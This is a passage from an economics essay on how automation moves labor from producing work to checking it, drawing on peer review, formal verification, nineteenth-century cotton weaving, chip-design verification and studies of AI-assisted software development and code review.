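Gan also compared papers that rest on mathematical proofs with papers that rest on benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by running the code again. The correlation between review scores and citations fell in both groups, from 0.55 to 0.38 for proofs and from 0.56 to 0.37 for benchmarks. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, which may explain the fall. Gan attributes the similarity between the groups to ICLR's reviewers, who read both kinds of paper and do not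 rerun the code. A result that a machine could check is less work to check only if someone sets up the machine check.

Reviewers may also volunteer less time when the papers get worse. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models an editor who cannot see a paper's quality directly and judges it by scope, because weaker researchers find ambitious work harder to produce. AI helps weaker researchers imitate stronger ones. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers, establish less knowledge per hour and may offer fewer hours, so science can end up with less verified knowledge even though researchers write more. In a version of the model where the editor can see quality directly, making papers easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge.

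Achim reports that in one large submission system, people accepted 43 percent of review invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so people were still accepting at least as many reviews as before. The figures show that reviewers became harder to recruit, but not that total reviewing time fell, as it can in Achim's model.

### Whether checking has to stay expensive

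Catalini and colleagues treat human time and experience as the limit on checking, but better tools can reduce the time or experience a check requires. One such tool is formal verification, a way of proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program meets a written specification. Writing these proofs by hand can take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. But a proof checker can score every attempted proof, so developers can use it to train AI systems to write them, which should reduce the expert work needed.

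A proof covers only the property it states, so a program that provably never crashes with a memory error can still compute a wrong answer. For the property it covers, though, a proof replaces years of waiting for an attacker to find a flaw with the time it takes to run a proof checker. Cheap proofs would therefore move part of the large program's security from the runaway risk zone to the safe zone.

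Producers can also make their work easier to check. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), the author of a scientific paper organizes its argument once, while every reader and reviewer has to reconstruct it. If an extra hour of the author's time saves ten minutes for each of 30 readers, it saves four hours overall. But the benefit goes to the readers, so authors have little reason to spend that hour unless journals require it.

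The cheapest way to check AI output is to use another AI system, but the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose one system gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and a second catches nine out of ten errors. Then 1 percent of all answers are wrong and still pass. If a third system catches nine out of ten of those, only 0.1 percent get through. But if the checkers were trained on the same data as the first system and all miss the same half of its errors, 5 percent of all answers are wrong and still pass, however many checkers the company adds. Because the systems agree, the company becomes more confident than it should be. Catalini and colleagues assume that this effect is large but do not measure it.

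Formal proofs avoid much of this problem because a proof checker applies fixed rules that aren't learned from data. The remaining risk is in the specification. If an AI system also writes the specification and it doesn't match what users need, the program will do the wrong thing even though the proof is valid.

### Checking or judgment

Deciding what a program should do is closer to human judgment, which Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb regard as the scarce input. They argue that as machines make prediction cheaper, judgment about what to do with the predictions becomes more valuable. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016) gives the example of a patient whose disease a machine has identified. The doctor and patient still have to weigh the risks and side effects of treatment, and cheaper diagnosis means more patients reach that decision.

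Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since narrowed this claim. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers the value of others. It also found that people will leave some decisions to machines even when a person would decide better, much as companies in the runaway risk zone skip checks. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), a lower price of prediction makes judgment more valuable only if the judgment is not too difficult.

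Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, describe a person who improves a piece of work in rounds until they can find nothing else to improve. If the chance of spotting another improvement is p and each improvement is worth M, the expected total is M × p ÷ (1 − p). The total is M for someone with a p of 50 percent and 4M for someone with a p of 80 percent. If an AI tool raises M from 10 to 15, the first person gains 5 and the second gains 20. The tool therefore always makes skill at spotting improvements, which they call opportunity judgment, more valuable. Skill at choosing an action once the facts are clear, such as a doctor's choice of treatment, becomes more valuable only if the tool does not reduce the person's own effort too much. They suggest that AI may at first narrow pay gaps, by replacing skill at carrying out the work, and later widen them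 as differences in judgment matter more.

Catalini and colleagues reply that AI will learn much of this judgment too, and that a person who can judge the work of one AI system cannot do the same for a hundred at once. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) goes further and treats judgment as already abundant, since AI can rank job applications and write peer reviews at almost no cost. In its account, checking, legitimacy and proof of where a result came from remain scarce. But the paper describes the machines' output as "competent-looking judgment", and someone still has to find out whether it is good. Someone also has to decide what the employer is looking for before AI can rank the applications.

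In the software example, the 40 that remains after AI writes the code covers deciding what to build and reviewing the result. Proofs and better tests could lower the cost of reviewing, and AI that learns what customers want could lower the cost of deciding. Evidence on how much time checking takes now is limited. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of the scientists who reported saving time with AI said they spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

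## Cotton weaving in the nineteenth century

In a New England cotton mill of the 1830s, a power loom wove the cloth while a weaver watched for mistakes. Over the rest of the century, mills automated much of this watching. By 1900 a yard of coarse cloth took about 4 percent of the weaving labor it had taken in 1810, yet the industry employed far more people. Most of its jobs disappeared only after 1950.

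### Watching for a broken thread

Cloth consists of lengthwise threads, the warp, and crosswise threads, the weft. A loom raises some of the warp threads, a shuttle carries the weft through the gap, and a comb-like bar pushes the new thread against the finished cloth. Each pass of the shuttle is a pick. Handloom weavers did all this themselves. Power looms, which reached American mills in 1814, did it mechanically, and a skilled weaver could tend two at once.

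In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, James Bessen (2008) used weaving manuals, mill accounts and working museum looms to estimate how often a weaver had to attend to a power loom. At 130 picks a minute, the speed Bessen uses for a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1835, the weft ran out about every 7 minutes and broke about every 28, and a warp thread broke about every 46. Each time, the weaver had to notice, stop the loom, mend or replace the thread, and restart. According to the US National Park Service, which still runs such looms, a loom that kept running with a broken warp thread or an empty shuttle made cloth that the mill had to sell cheaply or could not sell at all.

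Cloth was easy to check, since any trained weaver could spot a missing thread within seconds, but watching took up most of the day. Bessen's figures imply that a weaver with two looms in 1835 spent only about a quarter of each hour on mending, refilling and other handwork, and the rest watching.

A weaver could use some of that time to tend another loom, but each extra loom made it more likely that two would stop at once and one would stand idle. Weavers also took longer to notice faults. A loom that had lost its weft kept running, and the weaver had to wind it back, sometimes by hundreds of picks, before weaving could resume. Bessen estimated that the time this took grew in proportion to the number of looms.

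### Looms that stopped when a thread broke

Inventors dealt with these faults one at a time. A British inventor patented the protector in 1791. It stopped the loom if the shuttle was out of place after a pick. Without it, the bar could strike a stuck shuttle and break hundreds of threads, which took about 50 minutes to repair.

The weft fork stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. Bessen estimates that the device raised output per hour of labor by about 40 percent for a weaver with four looms, but output per loom by only about 9 percent. British inventors had it in the 1830s, but American mills didn't use it widely until the 1870s, when many were buying new looms and steam engines.

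The warp stop was harder to make worthwhile. A small wire hung on each warp thread and dropped when the thread broke, which stopped the loom. But a warp had about 1,800 threads, and workers had to pass each one through its own loop. The loops also caused more breaks, so mills had to starch the warp more heavily. On coarse cloth this extra labor largely canceled the gain, and few mills weaving it used warp stops before 1900.

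The Northrop loom, developed between 1889 and 1894, inserted a full bobbin automatically when the weft ran short, which removed the most frequent interruption. According to the caption of Getty Images' *Northrop single-shuttle "S" loom, 1939*, one weaver could look after 24 of these looms and produce 7,000 yards a week. They spread slowly at first, and in 1899 they made up 6.5 percent of American looms, many of them on trial. In *Labor Saving Looms* (1907), George Otis Draper, the manufacturer's company secretary, recalled that its first catalogue, in 1895, was so optimistic that it amused some readers.

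An early twentieth-century investigation, reprinted in Chest of Books' *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery*, found that automatic looms made cloth over a third of a cent per yard cheaper than ordinary looms did, almost entirely by saving weaving labor. Technology alone did not determine how many looms each weaver tended. According to Chest of Books' *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery Continued*, English weavers tended four looms on 29 of the 31 kinds of cloth compared, and on some cloths American weavers produced five times as much per hour. Bessen mentions union resistance to more looms per weaver as one reason British mills ran their looms faster instead.

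### Learning to tend more looms

Bessen's figures for coarse cloth show how much of the gain came from giving each weaver more looms.

| Year | Mill | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Minutes of weaving labor per yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | Handloom (reconstructed) | 1 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 1819 | Waltham, Massachusetts | 1.8 | 2.1 | 15.5 |
| 1835 | Lawrence Company, Lowell | 1.8 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
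| 1855 | Lawrence Company, Lowell | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1876 | Boott Mills, Lowell, with weft fork | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 1901 | Average of three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The Lawrence Company's weavers nearly doubled their output per hour between 1835 and 1855, though the company kept the same looms until 1867 and made only minor changes to them. Bessen attributes the gain to the weavers' learning. In 1842, during a depression, the Lowell mills gave each weaver a third loom. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. After about a year and a half the looms were back at their old speed, and each weaver was managing all three.

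The mill lost about 15 percent of a year's output to this learning, close to the 18 percent Bessen had calculated from the extra time new weavers needed to learn on three looms instead of two. The loss became worthwhile in 1842 because cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, so the lost output mattered less, and because weavers were staying longer in the job.

Output per weaver-hour at the mill grew 2.9 percent a year between 1835 and 1855, and Bessen attributes 2.5 points of that to learning and 0.3 to inventions. Over the whole century, output per weaver-hour grew 3.2 percent a year, and inventions account for about half or more of that growth. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), the published version of the study, concludes that most of the apparent labor-saving bias came from better workers, who spent less time monitoring the looms.

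Output rose in early 1844, after the mill had cut the rate per yard twice. Bessen argues that if weavers simply had to work harder, as some historians think, output should have peaked in the summer of 1842, when they had three looms and the mill still paid the old rate. The timing suggests that weavers were learning, but it doesn't rule out harder work, and Bessen accepts that they may have done both. His task times imply that a weaver spent more than three-quarters of each hour on handwork by 1901, compared with about a quarter in 1835.

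The weavers' pay rose much less than their output. By January 1843 the mill paid 28 percent less per yard than in early 1842, so a weaver who went from two looms to three with the same output per loom earned about 8 percent more for 50 percent more cloth. Between 1835 and 1855 hourly pay rose by 9.6 percent and output per hour by 82 percent.

### What happened to the handloom weavers

Factory spinning at first raised demand for Britain's handloom weavers, because someone had to weave the extra yarn. According to the local history site Cottontown, they earned £2 a week in 1805, but by the 1820s few earned as much as 35p in decimal currency. A power-loom weaver with four looms earned about 85p for a 69-hour week in 1839. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes a "golden age" that gave way to poverty and unemployment as power looms spread and the price of cloth fell.

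Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) finds that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of their research, adds that weavers' wages stayed low for decades while the cotton industry's profits and output boomed. An industry can therefore add workers while people in the old jobs lose most of their income.

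### Why jobs increased and then disappeared

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) reports that Americans consumed about 100 times as much cotton cloth at the end of the nineteenth century as at the start, while labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold. If imports and working hours stayed the same, the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Bessen's employment figures cover all production workers in the industry, including spinners. Weavers' output per hour rose about 25-fold, so the same calculation implies a fourfold increase in weaving labor.

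Buyers got most of the long-run gain. From 1820 to 1974, wages divided by the price of cotton sheeting rose at almost exactly the same rate as productivity. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour rose more than 800-fold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell by a factor of roughly a thousand.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, explains why cheaper cloth created jobs at first and not later. People will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, but they buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. In the model, people buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than its price, and the values of these uses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

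cloth bought per person = γ × [1 − Φ((ln(p/w) − μ) ÷ σ)]

Here p/w is the price of cloth relative to wages, γ is the most cloth a person would ever buy, μ and σ are the center and spread of the bell curve, and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. A price cut brings many new uses within reach when cloth is expensive and people buy little of it, but few when cloth is cheap and they already have nearly all they want.

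Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A 10 percent price cut would have raised sales by about 25 percent in 1810 and by about 0.2 percent in 1995. The model sets the price of cloth equal to its labor cost, so a fall in labor per yard raises employment when the elasticity is above 1. The software example has the same threshold when the AI is free. A 10 percent fall in labor per yard would have raised employment by about 13 percent in 1810 and lowered it by about 10 percent in 1995.

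The model fits two centuries of data closely, but a smooth trend would fit them too. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version, the predictions correlated at 0.97 with the originals. Incomes also rose as cloth got cheaper, and the main estimates treat a higher wage and a lower price as the same thing. The elasticities therefore describe how demand changed over a long period as cloth became more affordable, which is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of how buyers responded to price cuts.

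The number of production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth in the United States fell from about 350,000 in 1950 to 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the losses since 1950 to productivity growing faster than demand. For losses after 1995, the share was only 35 percent, because American clothing makers, who had bought much of the cloth, were losing out to foreign competitors.

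Bessen also tested the theory on computers, expecting them to create more jobs outside manufacturing, where he assumes demand is less saturated. From 1984 to 2007, industries outside manufacturing that used computers more added jobs about 1 percent a year faster, while in manufacturing, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year. After controlling for lasting differences between industries, he found that computer use was associated with slower job growth in both groups, more so in manufacturing.

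### What weaving can teach about AI

The cotton industry shows that an industry can automate most of the labor in each unit of output, including much of the checking, and still hire for decades. But the checks in weaving were unusually easy. A broken thread showed in the cloth at once, unlike a hidden security flaw, so a wire or a fork could detect it. Devices on the loom did not help mill owners decide which cloth would sell.

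Mills could also train the skilled weavers they needed. A weaver learned to manage three looms in about a year on the job, and many of the later weavers could not read or write. People who review software, by contrast, have mostly learned by writing it, which is the task AI is taking over.

Productivity in cotton textiles also grew slowly, at roughly 3 percent a year. At that rate, the labor needed to make a product takes 78 years to fall by nine-tenths. In the software example, the cost of writing code falls that much at once. If demand for software became saturated just as quickly, jobs could grow and then decline within one person's career.

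Every yard of cloth still took some of a weaver's time, so more cloth meant more weavers. Bessen points out that once machines do a whole job, demand no longer affects employment in it. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He limited his conclusions about AI to the following 10 or 20 years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

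## Chip design since the 1980s

In the early 1980s, engineers who had worked out what a circuit should compute usually still had to draw it gate by gate. Over the next decade or so, software took over most of the drawing. Chip companies then needed more engineers to check whether the circuit they had specified was the one they wanted.

### From a description to a chip

A digital chip consists mainly of logic gates and registers. A gate combines signals that are each 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A register stores a value until the next tick of the chip's clock.

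In *Logic synthesis speeds ASIC design*, de Geus (1989) writes that designers begin with code that describes the chip's behavior and simulate it to check that it does what they intended. They then rewrite it at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what each register receives at each clock tick. In a car, for example, a line of RTL might set the door warning to 1 if the door is open and the engine is on, or if the door is open and the headlights are on.

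The next step turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. Other software arranges the gates on the chip, and a factory prints the pattern onto silicon using a set of masks, which work like stencils. Manufacturing takes weeks and is fairly predictable, while design and checking take months or years and are hard to predict, according to ITRS's *Design* (2001), part of a roadmap the semiconductor industry used to plan its research. If engineers find a mistake only in the finished chip, the company usually has to change the design and pay for new masks, which is called a respin. A set of masks for one of today's most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

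### Why software could take over the translation

A word-for-word translation of the door warning needs three gates: one for door and engine, one for door and headlights, and one to combine their outputs. An engineer can use two by combining engine and headlights first and then adding the door. Both circuits give the same output for all eight combinations of the three inputs, so the smaller one is better.

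Logic synthesis software searches for such improvements automatically. It can score each candidate by its number of gates and by how long the slowest signal takes to get through. Aart de Geus led an early synthesis group at General Electric. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Aart de Geus* (2009), he says that people are very good at finding improvements with three or four gates, struggle with 30 and cannot do it with 300.

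The group's first test was a circuit of about 70 gates. According to *Technology X*, a first-hand account in Electronic Design, the software's version was 30 percent smaller and 30 percent faster than the engineers' own. Designers who had spent months on a circuit didn't believe that a computer had improved on it in hours. They couldn't tell whether the new netlist did the same thing, so the group wrote another program to turn netlists back into drawings the designers could read.

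De Geus left to found Synopsys, which repeated the demonstration on a circuit from the computer maker Sun. The software took minutes, and Sun's engineers then took two or three weeks to confirm that the result was right. In 1988 Synopsys announced Design Compiler, whose name became a synonym for logic synthesis, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. By 2009 de Geus put the software's share at 98 percent of the world's circuits, though as the company's founder he is not a neutral source.

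Machines can also do the checking that took Sun weeks. Trying every input is impractical for a large circuit, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations, and 64 inputs have 18 billion billion. *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, a 2006 IBM paper by Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, describes the usual method, called equivalence checking. The software pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. This divides the chip into small pieces of logic without memory, and the software proves that both versions of each piece always produce the same output. The method works on the largest chips and is the most widely used kind of formal verification in the industry.

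Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Your FPGA Synthesis Flow Requires Verification* calls equivalence checking key to making synthesis mainstream. The dates only partly support this. According to a timeline by SemiWiki, an industry website, IBM had equivalence checking in 1978, a year before it used synthesis. But design-software companies adopted the method only in the mid-1990s, when many of their customers already used synthesis and had been relying on simulation and their own inspection.

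Equivalence checking has also influenced which designs engineers try. If an engineer moves logic from one side of a register to the other, the registers no longer pair up, the quick proof fails, and the team has to test the chip's behavior again. Baumgartner and colleagues report that designers often kept a less efficient circuit to avoid that risk. IBM built a more powerful checker for such changes, but it needed far more computing and could handle only much smaller designs.

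Designers also had to give up some techniques, such as adjusting the sizes of individual transistors inside a gate, because the software could handle only simpler building blocks. Much of the knowledge in the early software came from them. When a designer at General Electric saw a better arrangement of gates, de Geus's group added it to the program as a rule, which the program could then apply to every later circuit.

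### Whether the description is right

Equivalence checking proves that the gates match the RTL. If the RTL contains a mistake, the gates will contain it too, and the proof will still succeed.

Engineers look for such mistakes mainly by simulation, in which they feed the RTL selected inputs and compare the results with the specification. According to ITRS's *Design* (2011), teams manage to check only a vanishingly small fraction of what a chip can do. Formal proofs can cover every case, but in 2011 they worked only on small and medium-sized designs, and even experts often could not predict whether a proof would finish. On some designs with fewer than a hundred registers, every known method failed.

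In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor, introduced in 1993, sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Any single division is easy to check on paper, but there are far too many pairs of numbers to try them all, so a mistake like this can go unnoticed. The flaw cost Intel $475 million, according to slides by Oski Technology, a formal verification company.

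Division has a definition that everyone accepts, but most of what a chip does depends on a specification that people wrote for that chip, and the specification may be wrong. Suppose a phone's specification requires the chip to switch off the screen after 30 seconds without a touch. The RTL does this, the gates match the RTL and the chip passes every test. Customers then find that the screen goes dark every 30 seconds while they watch a film. No tool that compares the chip with its specification can find this fault, because the chip meets the specification.

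In large chips, the missing requirement often concerns how parts interact. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a finished product can fail even when every block is correct and every formal property holds, because different teams own the parts and nobody wrote down their assumptions about one another.

How often functional flaws come from the specification is disputed. In *What ARE the Root Causes of Functional Flaws?*, De Luna (2018) adds two causes that engineers named in a survey, changes to the specification and errors or gaps in it, and finds that together they outweigh design errors. Adding them may count some flaws twice, and De Luna was marketing director at Agnisys, which sells design tools. In the 2022 edition of the same survey, design errors were the leading single cause and had become more common.

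### More engineers to do the checking

The survey comes from Siemens EDA, which has studied chip projects with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if companies worry about verification. Its article on why first attempts fail ends by promoting its products. No other survey has followed the subject for as long.

Checking takes about half of a chip project's time. Siemens' *The 2018 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found an average of 53 percent, nearly unchanged since 2012, and Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* again found roughly half.

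The number of verification engineers on chip projects has grown much faster than the number of designers. According to Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2022), the average project's peak number of verification engineers rose 6.2 percent a year between 2007 and 2022, while its peak number of design engineers rose 2.7 percent a year. By 2022, projects had about 2.5 times as many verification engineers and 1.5 times as many designers as in 2007. The ratio rose from about six verification engineers for every ten designers to about one for each designer, and processor projects often have five for each designer. Designers themselves spent 49 percent of their time on verification in 2022. If verification engineers did nothing else, verification took up about three-quarters of the two groups' combined time.

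Synthesis cannot fully explain this growth. It was already standard when the survey began, so there are no figures from before its arrival for comparison. Chips also changed enormously. The circuit in General Electric's first test had about 70 gates, while Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, by Oski Technology's count. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows faster than the number of parts. Ten blocks form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair may need tests. Synthesis contributed indirectly, because nobody could have drawn these chips by hand.

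The number of verification engineers per project increased by 12.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2014 and then hardly at all until 2018, although chips kept growing. Siemens attributes the pause to better verification methods. Checking can therefore become more productive as well, at least for a time.

Yet fewer chips now work at the first attempt. According to Siemens, the share of projects that needed no respin was about 30 percent for some twenty years, then fell to 24 percent in 2022, 14.4 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2026.

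The fall since 2022 is hard to interpret. Siemens changed how it finds survey participants in 2024, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution in comparing exact figures across that change. The 2024 and 2026 surveys are more comparable, but many of the 320 chip engineers in the 2026 survey work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Respins also have causes other than faulty logic, such as power, timing and the software built into the chip. Carmakers and cloud companies that used to buy chips now design their own, often without the experience to know which faults to look for. Siemens says its data do not establish a cause.

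AI has begun to help check chip designs. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants report using it beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent describe it as broadly integrated. The main uses are finding the causes of failures, writing tests and measuring how much of the design the tests have covered. Verification engineers spent 44 percent of their time tracing failures in 2018, more than on any other task, so AI could save many hours there. Someone still has to anticipate how people will use the chip, such as to watch a film on a phone.

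### Who gained from cheaper design

The 2011 roadmap estimates that an engineer could design about 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and about 1.2 million a year by 2011. Its example chip, for a portable consumer device, has 48.9 million gates.

| | At 1990 productivity | At 2011 productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per engineer per year | 4,000 | 1.2 million |
| Engineer-years for the chip | 12,225 | 41 |
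| Hardware design cost, at 2011 rates | $7.7 billion | $25.7 million |

*The cost of designing one chip, from the roadmap's model. Its figures imply about $630,000 a year per engineer, including design software.*

Without the better methods, companies would have built smaller chips or none. No company would have paid $7.7 billion for this chip, so the difference does not measure actual savings.

By the roadmap's estimate, design productivity grew 31 percent a year between 1990 and 2011. Industry experts had expected a crisis. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) reported that chip complexity was growing by about 60 percent a year and design productivity by about 20 percent. Ten years at those rates would have required about 18 times as many engineers per chip. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, concluded that the industry never felt the effects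 of this gap, but warned that a gap in verification would be harder to close.

Much of that growth came from using the same blocks in many chips. The roadmap credits three waves of reuse with multiplying output per engineer by about 18, and all other improvements together by about 16. Its figures start in 1990, so they may miss much of the early gain from synthesis. Reused blocks have already passed their tests, so the work of checking them is spread over many products. The 2022 survey found that projects with little verification work tended to use many previously checked blocks.

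Engineers received a small part of the gain. In the roadmap's model, the cost of employing an engineer, including overhead, is $181,568 in 1990 and rises by 5 percent in most later years, reaching about $430,000 in 2011. That is 2.4 times the 1990 cost, while US consumer prices rose by about 70 percent. An engineer's output rose 300-fold over the same period. The labor costs are planning assumptions, which are weaker evidence than payroll records.

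Design-software companies also earned much less than the gains their tools made possible. In the model, the cost of software per engineer was $99,301 in 1990 and usually rose by 3.9 percent a year, more slowly than the cost of the engineer. The price of software depended on how many engineers used it and little on how many gates they produced. The business still grew large. Synopsys started with $4.7 million from investors in 1987, and Chip History Center's *The History of EDA* describes it as a multi-billion-dollar company and the largest supplier in its field.

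Companies used most of the gain to design larger chips. By the model's figures, the cost of designing one gate fell from about $70 in 1990 to 53 cents in 2011, but companies used so many more gates that the cost of a whole design rose. The roadmap's example of a chip for a handheld device cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and $25.7 million in 2011. Cheaper manufacturing also encouraged larger chips, so cheaper design explains only part of the demand for them. The model does not measure how much of the benefit chipmakers kept as profit and how much went to people who bought phones and computers.

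The larger chips also needed more software. Writing it added $14.1 million to the cost of the 2011 example, and between 2007 and 2010 the software for such a chip cost more to develop than the hardware.

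## Software development: output, jobs and pay

Suppose an online shop wants a button that lets customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. A compiler rejects the code within seconds if it breaks the rules of the programming language, and a test can confirm that the file lists the right orders. Within weeks, the shop can tell from usage figures whether customers wanted the button. It takes much longer to learn whether another developer can easily change the code, because nobody finds out until someone needs to change it. If a stranger can download someone else's orders by altering a number in the web address, the shop may learn of the flaw only after a theft.

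Most companies therefore add human review. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, asks for any corrections and approves it before it is merged into the shared code. Unlike running a compiler or a test, this review takes an experienced person's time.

### How much code AI writes

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated, and engineers approved, 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, reported in October 2026 that AI agents took part in one in three pull requests, up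 from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that search a codebase, edit files and run tests on their own. Users kept only 44 percent of the agents' code in the changes they saved, and they corrected, interrupted or otherwise resisted the agent in 44 percent of turns.

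Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind also saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

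Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both accounts could be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI might do much of the extra work while the pace stays the same. Still, an outsider cannot tell from these accounts how much faster DeepMind works with AI than without it.

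### Measuring a single developer's speed

The best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster (Quartz, 2026), so a survey would have wrongly shown a speedup.

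METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took the original developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

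Which tasks developers submit can change the result a lot. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of a developer's work and 60 percent on the other half, for an average of 35 percent. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the measured saving is 10 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

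A METR researcher used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff, recorded in January 2026, to estimate how much time AI saved them. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time the staff member had spent. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain because people choose which tasks to give to an agent and would never have done some of them by hand (METR, 2026).

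### More code, little more software

Studies of whole companies avoid some of these problems because they count what developers produce under normal conditions. They find large increases in code and much smaller increases in finished software.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. It covered autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; interactive agents, which work alongside a developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 firms using data from the software company Jellyfish, and Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes their findings at length. The analytics company Faros AI examined 1,255 teams in 2025 and compared heavy users of AI with the rest,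 according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

| Study | Code produced | Finished work |
|---|---|---|
| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) | 30 percent more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | 23 percent more pull requests | No significant change in the rate of completing planned work |
| Faros AI | 98 percent more merged pull requests | 21 percent more tasks completed |

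Of the 30 percent for releases, about 10 points come from autocomplete and 20 from interactive agents. The researchers made no estimate for autonomous agents, which cannot publish software themselves, according to MIT Sloan. The same study found a broad increase in new apps in four app stores since early 2025 but no matching increase in downloads or reviews. Many of the new apps apparently have few or no users, so even a count of releases may overstate the amount of useful software.

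The figures could also understate the gain. They cover public projects and app stores but not companies' internal software, and code written today may reach users months later. A blog review of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* objects that programming is not a mechanical process in which lines become commits and commits become releases. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. Chen and Stratton partly address this by finding no change in the size or complexity of the planned work that companies tracked.

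In their data the delay occurs in review. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49 percent, reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often, and the number of comments per pull request rose by 35 percent. Firms responded by assigning more people to review, and reviewers' share of workers rose by 14 percent. Eighty percent of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI agents wrote only 23.3 percent of review comments. Faros AI found that heavy users of AI took 91 percent longer to review pull requests, which were 154 percent larger on average.

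### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how code review changed at a mid-sized company that sells business software and places no limit on its developers' use of AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

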